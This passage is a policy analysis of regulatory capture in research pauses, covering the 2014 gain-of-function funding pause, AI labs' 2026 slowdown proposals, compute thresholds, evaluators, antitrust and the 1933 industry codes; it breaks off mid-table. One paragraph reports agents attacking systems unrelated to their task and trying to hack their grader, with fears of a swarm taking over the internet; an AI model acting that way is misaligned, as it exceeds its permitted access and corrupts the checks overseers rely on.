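The government acted after accidents at its own laboratories in 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, reported shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactivated, forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and a mild flu strain contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the country's safest. A group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been measured. A rival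 group, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely.

### What the pause covered

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Scientists could still test natural strains, unless the tests were likely to make the strains more dangerous. In November the government said in an FAQ that the pause did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes (U.S. Government, 2014).

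The pause was an executive decision about funding, and Congress passed no statute. The government needs no new law to stop paying for research, but it cannot forbid privately funded experiments without authority from Congress, so it could only ask private funders and their researchers to join voluntarily. Agencies stopped projects running under federal contracts, but they only asked scientists with existing federal grants to pause. Nobody risked prison or a fine, and the executive could change or end the pause without a vote. An AI pause of this kind would barely affect the leading labs, which depend mainly on private money.

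The pause was to last until the government completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy on such research. As in the Sanders-Casar bill, lifting the pause depended on officials finishing a task, not on the research becoming safer. The government expected to finish in less than a year but took more than three.

### The exceptions

A footnote in the announcement let the head of the funding agency exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". A scientist who wanted an exemption approached the official managing the project's grant or contract. Agency staff then considered whether the pause covered the experiments and whether they were urgent enough. If they answered yes to both, the head of the agency made the final decision in writing. The published procedure did not involve anyone outside the agency or require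 the agency to publish its reasons.

Epstein stresses the word "urgently". Even necessary research did not qualify if it could wait for the new policy.

NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, put the number affected at 18 projects and contracts, 7 of which (39%) later received exceptions. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, gave higher figures when the pause ended. He told the New York Times that it had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them, on flu or MERS, had since received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

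Agencies could also release a project by deciding that the pause had never covered it. In its letters, NIH asked scientists to assess whether their own experiments met the definition, and the funding agency settled doubtful cases. This makes the extent of the pause hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) counts 18 letters to 14 institutions, but its author could not determine with certainty which of an initial 36 projects had stopped.

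### How the pause ended

NIH played a large part in the process that would end the pause. Its Office of Science Policy administered the biosecurity board and managed the deliberations. NIH also commissioned and supervised the main study of risks and benefits, which the contractor Gryphon Scientific carried out.

The board did show some independence from NIH, however. In a May 2016 draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the NSABB Working Group praised the study but pointed out a serious limitation. Gryphon had compared altered flu viruses with the 1918 strain, which caused one of the worst pandemics in history, so the extra risk from altering a virus looked small. The working group wanted additional review before agencies funded any project likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent.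 It also recommended oversight of such research regardless of who funded it, which would have gone further than the pause.

The White House published guidance based on the board's work in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted its own version that December, and NIH lifted its pause on the 19th. No other department adopted an equivalent policy, so Epstein thinks the 2014 pause remained in force for the rest of the government.

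Under the 2017 framework, a group at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, reviewed proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work. If the department rejected a project, NIH could not fund it.

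The department reviewed only four projects in seven years. Two were left over from the pause, and it approved both with changes. It funded a third without the part that involved enhanced pathogens and turned down the fourth. That record suggests the reviewers were willing to intervene, but they saw only what NIH sent them. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, a committee inside one of NIH's institutes decides which outside proposals need the department's review. The institute can also let scientists remove the risky part of a proposal to avoid the review.

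Epstein finds the low number surprising and compares it with a survey of biosafety professionals. Of 361 who answered, 63 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If they understood it correctly, most of the relevant research never reached the department.

### The dispute over Wuhan

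The best-known argument about the definition concerns a 2014 NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research group. The grant paid for some work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there replaced a bat coronavirus's spike protein, the part that attaches to a host's cells, with spikes from other bat coronaviruses. They then tested the new viruses in mice engineered to carry the human version of the protein that the spike attaches to.

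NIH decided that the pause did not cover this work, and later that the 2017 framework did not cover it either. As a condition of the grant, though, the scientists had to stop and report to NIH if a new virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Emails in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a report by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, suggest that some NIH reviewers had doubts about experiments they later cleared.

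Critics argue that the pause should have applied because the scientists were creating viruses that might infect people more easily. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the changes did not make it more transmissible. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that made the grant, denied it. Epstein thinks they were using the term differently. Paul meant research that made a virus more dangerous, which the Wuhan work did, while Fauci meant research that required the department's review. In Epstein's view, NIH was entitled to make that judgement because the definition left so much to interpretation.

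None of this shows that the research caused the COVID-19 pandemic. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic virus, and there is no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin. The dispute matters here because NIH decided that the definition did not cover the Wuhan project, so it never had to grant an exception, which would have required finding that the work was urgent.

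### The order of May 2025 and the new policy

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A stricter review policy from 2024 was due to take effect the next day. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy.

The question of who would interpret the definition soon became a problem again. NIH's leadership asked Fauci's former institute for a list of projects that might be covered. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the institute's staff first cut the list to the projects they judged truly dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and demanded the full list.

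The staff may have been protecting research they had funded, or they may have been applying specialist knowledge correctly. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. About half of the 40 suspended projects were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some others were antibody studies with no direct connection to pathogens. Overruling experts with a stake in the research may have made the suspension too broad.

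The U.S. Government issued the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Projects that might fall into this category must go to a new independent review body. The suspension continues until agencies have set up the reviews and issued detailed guidance, for which they have 180 days. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and the policy acknowledges that stopping such work would take a statute.

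The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the 2014 pause "excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. He thinks the new policy could be either too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

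### Did NIH capture the pause?

The text of the 2014 pause shows that the government wanted to stop paying for certain dangerous experiments while it weighed their risks and benefits, unless the work was too urgent to wait. An exception for research that could have waited would have departed from that public purpose, and NIH would have been responsible because its director made the decision. The case for capture therefore depends on whether the excepted projects were really urgent.

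There is reason to be suspicious of the exceptions, because NIH had already judged these projects worth funding and was likely to be sympathetic to claims that they were necessary. Exceptions for 7 of 18 projects, or 10 of 21, also seem like a lot under such a strict standard.

NIH defends the exceptions by saying the public needed the research. This is plausible, since flu and MERS were both infecting people at the time. But the pause covered only flu, SARS and MERS, so a project's focus on flu or MERS is weak evidence that it was urgent. Experts also disagree about whether such research has helped produce vaccines or treatments. Of the eight GAO interviewed, four thought it had and four did not.

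The length of the pause and the limited use of exceptions are evidence against capture. More than half of the affected projects received no exception, and two of those waited until 2018 for a review by the department. An agency determined to protect its projects could have excepted nearly all of them and hurried the new policy through.

On balance, the record suggests that the funder decided its own exceptions. It doesn't establish that the funder abused this power, or that every excepted project was urgent. Capture is unproven, but the pause was badly designed because outsiders had so few ways to check the exceptions.

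The government's 2013 rules for H5N1 experiments had already required review at a level above the funding agency, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. The 2014 exception clause omitted this safeguard. Later policies handled urgent research in different ways.

| Policy | Treatment of urgent research | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Exception if "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, with no fixed expiry | Head of the funding agency |
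| 2017 framework | No waiver from review | Department, above NIH |
| 2024 policy | Waiver of oversight in a declared emergency, for a renewable 180 days | Head of the department or agency |
| 2026 policy | Faster review in a declared emergency or if critical to national security | Review body recommends, funding agency decides |

Under the 2026 policy, the funding agency still makes the final decision on doubtful projects. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would instead create an independent board that could approve or refuse federal funding for high-risk biological research.

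An AI pause could easily recreate NIH's conflict of interest. The Department of Defense would have the same conflict if it could grant waivers for models it had ordered. So would a department that granted waivers while promoting the AI industry, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Moving waivers to an independent body would not be enough if the department with the conflict could still decide which models the pause covered. It could then let a model proceed without a waiver by deciding that the pause did not apply, as NIH did with the Wuhan grant.

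## The leading labs' own proposals for slower development

NIH funded risky virus research and also decided which projects could continue during the pause on that research. The companies that an AI slowdown would restrict are involved even earlier, because their leaders are proposing the rules. In November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for slower development. Neither plan is a general pause, but if Congress wanted one, it could easily borrow the plans' thresholds, tests and inspectors.

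### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

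The September essay proposed three steps. First, labs would admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. The outline has five parts and, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

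1. **Risk assessments.** A lab would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model. The government could block its release, and also its training or use inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them.
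4. **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** A lab could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development seems possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. The fifth part of the outline could still produce a pause. If no lab could show the required safety gains, all of them would have to wait at the threshold until the testers were satisfied.

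Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the plan to hurt the company, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

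The voluntary wait is much milder than the proposed legal one. If a lab trains a stronger model every 120 days, the voluntary 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of its research about 12% of the time. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time.

Parts of Amodei's reasoning raise concerns about capture. In the September essay, he says that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the November essay, he adds that a responsible company has more influence on its competitors when it leads. He offers this as a reason for careful companies to stay ahead, but it also gives Anthropic a public-spirited argument for rules that preserve its lead.

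### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

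Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability $p_i$, for each of $N$ words. Its loss $L$ and perplexity are then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

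A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that methods for harnessing it come afterwards. He published OpenAI's own record, although it would help competitors see where the company stood. Perplexity also has an advantage over counting computation. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, which a limit on the amount of computation would miss.

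Anthropic's chief science officer replied within a fortnight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections to a limit based on perplexity: the measure misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Labs measure perplexity before it begins, so the measure doesn't account for it.

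### Which lab each rule would stop first

Suppose labs may not train a model with a perplexity below 3.0. Lab X has reached 3.1 and Lab Y only 3.5, but Lab Y does more reinforcement learning, so their finished products are equally good. The limit therefore leaves Lab Y much more room to improve. Both labs now have a reason to spend their money on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan predicts. A lab could also stop the first stage of training just short of the limit and teach the model the rest later.

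Other rules would fall first on other labs.

| Rule | Lab it would probably restrict first | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on perplexity | The one that predicts text best | More reinforcement learning |
| Limit on training computation | The one with the largest training runs | More efficient methods |
| Wait before using a new model in research | The one that relies most on its own models for research | Calling the research safety work |
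| Tests that can block a model | The one whose newest model has the weakest safeguards | Influence over the choice of tests |
| Revenue threshold | The one with the most paying customers | Living on investors' money |

The published figures neither confirm nor rule out the natural suspicion that OpenAI likes perplexity because the measure would restrict Anthropic first, or that Anthropic dislikes it for the same reason. Perplexity depends on the text a model has to predict, and OpenAI used its own code, so the two companies' scores are not directly comparable. A regulator would need a common test, and the labs would have strong opinions about which text to use.

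The effect of the waiting period depends just as much on how "significantly more capable" is defined. If it means better than any existing model, only the leader has to wait while its competitors catch up, much as they did under the ceiling in the three-lab example. If it means better than the same company's previous model, every frontier lab has to wait and the leader is less likely to be overtaken.

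Anthropic's 14-day rule lets safety and security staff use the new model from the start. That makes sense because they need to study it, but a single experiment can often make a model both more reliable and more capable. Under a law with this exemption, an official would have to decide what counted as safety research while knowing far less about the experiment than the lab.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes perplexity-style measures and other technical limits as imperfect proxies for risk. In the long term, the group would prefer to limit the risk itself and have independent assessors enforce the limit. Its example is a maximum existential risk of 1% a month, or about 11% over a year ($1 - 0.99^{12}$). Labs would find such a rule harder to evade by changing their training methods, but it would give the assessors enormous power, because nobody can directly observe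 whether a lab's monthly risk is 0.5% or 2%.

### The compute threshold and the start-ups

In October 2026, a draft AI bill reportedly written by Anthropic was circulating. It set its threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, the same as in the Sanders-Casar bill. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, objected that this threshold would eventually cover start-ups.

Some rough arithmetic supports this. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models in 2023, can do about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A run of $10^{25}$ operations therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at a rent of $2 an hour. (Staff and failed experiments would cost more.) If the price of computation halves every two years, the cost in millions of dollars after $t$ years is

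$$C(t) = 14 \times 2^{-t/2}.$$

A start-up with $5 million to spend on computation could cross the threshold after about three years. Its model would by then be far behind the frontier if the leading labs had kept increasing the size of their training runs. If the threshold were $10^{26}$, the same start-up could not cross it for nearly ten years.

The start-up would then face the same legal duties as a large company. If tests and audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. An incumbent that disliked the paperwork could still welcome such a rule because it would burden smaller rivals more.

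Whether this is a flaw depends on what the law is meant to prevent. If a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations can help a novice make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous when a small company can afford to build it, and the law should cover that company. If the main worry is that the newest models advance faster than society's defences, a model several years behind the frontier matters much less and the line should rise. More efficient methods complicate both views, because developers need less computation each year to get the same abilities. A fixed line can therefore cover harmless start-ups and still miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

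LawAI, a law and AI research institute, defends thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It compares them to speed limits, where choosing 65 miles an hour rather than 66 is always somewhat arbitrary. This comparison addresses the complaint that any line is arbitrary, but not Sacks's complaint.

Legislators can spare small firms by raising the compute threshold or adding a revenue test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does both: it covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Obernolte-Trahan draft uses the same revenue figure. A test based on spending on AI research would also exempt most start-ups, but would still cover a well-funded lab with little revenue.

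Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge has a plausible basis, since Anthropic is one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply. But the plan would also restrict Anthropic's own training, and Lawfare has noted that Amodei has long asked legislators to exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A fixed threshold of $10^{25}$ is hard to reconcile with that request. If Anthropic did write the October draft, its reaction to a proposal to raise the threshold would be better evidence of its motives than Amodei's essays.

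Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks responded to the September essay by telling the labs to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a lab can slow down on its own to some extent. But Amodei notes that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that waited much longer alone could lose its place to a less careful competitor. OpenAI likewise says its September decision to pause training and testing of its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost".

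### Evaluators who depend on the lab they watch

Amodei gives METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an example of a suitable evaluator, and cites banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the precedent counts against the plan. Bank supervisors have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited in by a lab has no legal right to be there and no fines to back it up.

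Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who had the same skills and worked in the same office for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In the year before the collapse, Enron paid Andersen more for consulting and other services than for auditing.

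He also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. An episode in November partly supports this. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) reports that METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and complained that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was evidently willing to criticise the company in public, but it could not make Anthropic publish the evidence, so outsiders had little means of checking its conclusions.

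The November outline addresses part of Karpf's objection. Labs would have to accept evaluators from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, and could no longer dismiss them at will. Evaluators' pay would remain a problem unless the law also specified who hired them and whether they could later work for the lab.

Even supervisors with legal authority may defer to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. Its staff were public employees with access and legal powers, but his 2009 report found that they had been too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up. The banking precedent that Amodei offers as a model therefore also shows how supervision can fail.

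### Existing law and political favouritism

Karpf complains more broadly that Amodei consistently asks for regulation that would help Anthropic by requiring its rivals to adopt practices it already follows. As an alternative, Karpf cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. Khan argues that the FTC could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

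Using existing law would reduce the risk of capture because it needs no new threshold, licence or waiver, so the labs have fewer provisions to influence. It would also apply to the companies that helped to design the alternative. However, liability works mainly after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Existing consumer law also does not clearly let the FTC stop a lab from training a model that it has not sold to anyone. Amodei argues that the country needs both liability and new regulation.

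A president might also abuse the power to block models by punishing one lab or rewarding another. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed compulsory tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wanted to confine the blocking power to these four risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. The November outline calls for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

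Reason finds this naive because the Trump administration has already blocked Anthropic's models in a way the magazine considers arbitrary and secretive. It also objects that Amodei does not define "unacceptable risk", the standard for blocking a model. Amodei could reply that the government blocked the models without a proper process, and that this is the best argument for having one. Written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to the courts would make favouritism harder to hide. But a broad standard would give officials who wanted to punish a lab a lawful way to do so, and judges tend to defer to the government on technical questions of safety.

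The two leading labs also differ over state laws, which could limit a president hostile or friendly to them. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to add stricter rules. An earlier OpenAI framework included preemption of state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised that framework for describing preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors on which everything else would depend. If Congress enacted the most fully described parts of such a plan first, the labs would be free of state law before anyone could enforce the federal rules.

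### The White House Accord

For now the main national arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

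Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson had taken a similar position two weeks earlier, when he opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe.

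The accord's signatories disagree about what they signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks, speaking for the administration's side, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Politicians who oppose regulation can now cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, which would help a company seeking what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture.

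The accord could also have the opposite effect. It says that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. By the time Congress acts, six of the world's richest companies might already have written a full set of rules for themselves. Google can easily afford a board committee and an external auditor, but both would be a serious burden for a company with 30 employees. No start-up signed the accord or was promised a seat at the meetings.

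Turning industry standards into law is common and often sensible, because engineers know things that legislators do not. But Congress needs to examine the standards for itself. If a later law required "the practices established under the accord", the companies could change their legal duties by agreeing to new practices at their next meeting.

### Joint slowdowns and antitrust law

Antitrust law may prevent the labs from slowing down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to delay better products looks much like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

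On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the essay. The subscribers argue that the product they pay for improves more slowly if the sellers stop competing to improve it.

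Anyone bringing an antitrust case against the labs will have to show an agreement, and public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of one. The labs' leaders may each have been expressing an opinion or asking the government to act. The Supreme Court protected such requests in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which involved the same rivalry between railways and trucks that Stigler studied. A group of railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking a law, even if their purpose is to harm their rivals.

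A safety motive would not excuse a private agreement among the labs to pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since that was a question for Congress. Together the two cases give the labs a reason to seek legislation, because they can legally lobby together for a pause that shuts out newcomers but can't agree among themselves to pause.

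The president's approval would not give the labs much protection either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to keep prices up argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court ruled that informal approval gave them no immunity. If the labs moved from discussing safety standards to discussing release dates at their regular meetings under the White House Accord, they could not safely rely on Trump's signature.

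Saunders writes that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the labs asked for. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell labs that they may share information about dangerous incidents, for example, without letting them agree on when to release new models.

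### The industry codes of 1933

The United States once tried a very broad antitrust waiver. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry draw up a "code of fair competition", which became law when the president approved it. The government hoped to stop the fall in prices and wages during the Great Depression. Companies accepted minimum wages, shorter hours and workers' right to organise, and in return their actions under the codes were exempt from antitrust law.

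Trade associations wrote most of the codes, which numbered more than 500 within two years. Many codes banned sales below cost or required companies to announce their prices in advance, which made it easy to spot anyone who undercut the rest. The cotton textile code limited mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. This spread the available work more widely but also capped what an efficient mill could produce. The rule resembles a limit on how much computation a lab may use.

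Small businesses complained so much that President Roosevelt appointed a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow. In 1934 the board reported that large companies dominated many of the codes and used them against small competitors. The Supreme Court struck down the system in *Schechter Poultry* (1935), partly because Congress had put too few limits on the lawmaking power it handed over.

In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004), Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian compared the actual recovery with a model of recovery under normal competition. They calculated that prices in 19 industries averaged 23% above the level they would otherwise have reached. In their model, policies that limited competition and raised wages account for about 60% of the gap between output and its earlier trend. That share includes the effects of policies that continued after the codes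 ended, such as stronger unions and weak antitrust enforcement.

Gauti Eggertsson reached the opposite conclusion about output in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012). Prices had been falling and interest rates were near zero, so people had good reason to put off spending. By raising prices, the codes led people to expect inflation, which made borrowing and spending more attractive. In Eggertsson's model, the codes therefore increased output, but only because of these unusual conditions. The codes raise prices in both models, but the models differ in how higher prices affect a depressed economy.

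Evidence from a single industry avoids some of this dispute. Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth studied cement plants in *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (2013). Before the code, a plant tended to charge more if its nearest neighbour had higher costs, as expected if the two were competing. Under the code that relationship disappeared, which suggests the plants had stopped competing on price.

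The comparison with AI is imperfect because cement and cotton did not threaten the public. Producing less of them was simply a loss, whereas slower progress in AI could prevent a disaster. Nor can we predict chatbot prices from the size of the price increases in the 1930s. The period is more useful as evidence of how companies behave. Once they could lawfully write rules together, many used the opportunity to protect their prices and restrain smaller rivals. Amodei's proposed waiver is much narrower, but labs allowed to discuss when to train their next models would also learn when they could safely stop cutting prices on their current ones.

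## The 2009 US tobacco law: a public health measure backed by the market leader

Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, helped write the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, which Congress passed in June 2009. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco for the first time. Leading health groups had campaigned for it, while the second- and third-largest cigarette companies had fought it. It let existing cigarettes stay on sale but required most new ones to get FDA permission first. A pause on frontier AI could likewise let companies keep selling existing models while new ones wait for permission.

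### How health groups and Philip Morris came to support the same bill

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes using its powers over drugs and medical devices, and the tobacco industry sued. The Supreme Court struck down the FDA's rule in 2000. Drugs and devices have to be safe and effective, and no cigarette is safe, so the Court reasoned that the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, which Congress had plainly not intended. The FDA now needed a new law from Congress to regulate tobacco.

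Philip Morris had begun to want a law too. In a 1998 memo that Anne Landman describes, the company's lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting regulation to preserve the principle that adults may choose to accept the risks of smoking. But the same year, the company initially supported a Senate tobacco bill, then led a $40 million industry campaign against it after Senator John McCain increased the companies' financial liability. The bill fell three votes short, according to *Tobacco Regulation Bill Is Expected to Pass Senate*, a 2009 news report.

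Philip Morris also hoped to repair its reputation. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that in the company's own market research, 63% of the public felt FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

Health groups wanted the FDA to have broad powers and thought a weak law would be worse than none, but they needed votes in Congress. Redhead and Burrows (2007), in *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, trace the bill to months of negotiations in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of health groups, the "Baptists" in Yandle's terms, and Philip Morris, the biggest "bootlegger". The compromise let the FDA order companies to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it, and barred the agency from banning all cigarettes. More than 1,000 health, medical and religious groups endorsed the 2009 bill.

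Philip Morris, which stood to profit from the law, also paid for much of the industry's lobbying. Its parent company, Altria, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million that the tobacco industry had spent on lobbying since 2003, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*.

### Why rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

In 2009 Philip Morris had about 51% of the American cigarette market and the leading brand, Marlboro. Reynolds American, which made Camel, had about 28% (Higgins 2009, *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*). Lorillard was third, with roughly 10%.

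Opponents were already calling the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" in 2007. An analyst quoted by Oneindia (2007) said that smaller companies did not want "the clock to stop" while Camel had 10% of the market. Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* reported that a Reynolds spokesman had called an earlier version the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". Reynolds had commercial reasons to say so, but the bill did contain two ways to freeze market shares.

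The first was a grandfather clause. It divided tobacco products by the date on which they reached the market.

| Product | What the maker had to show | On sale during the review? |
|---|---|---|
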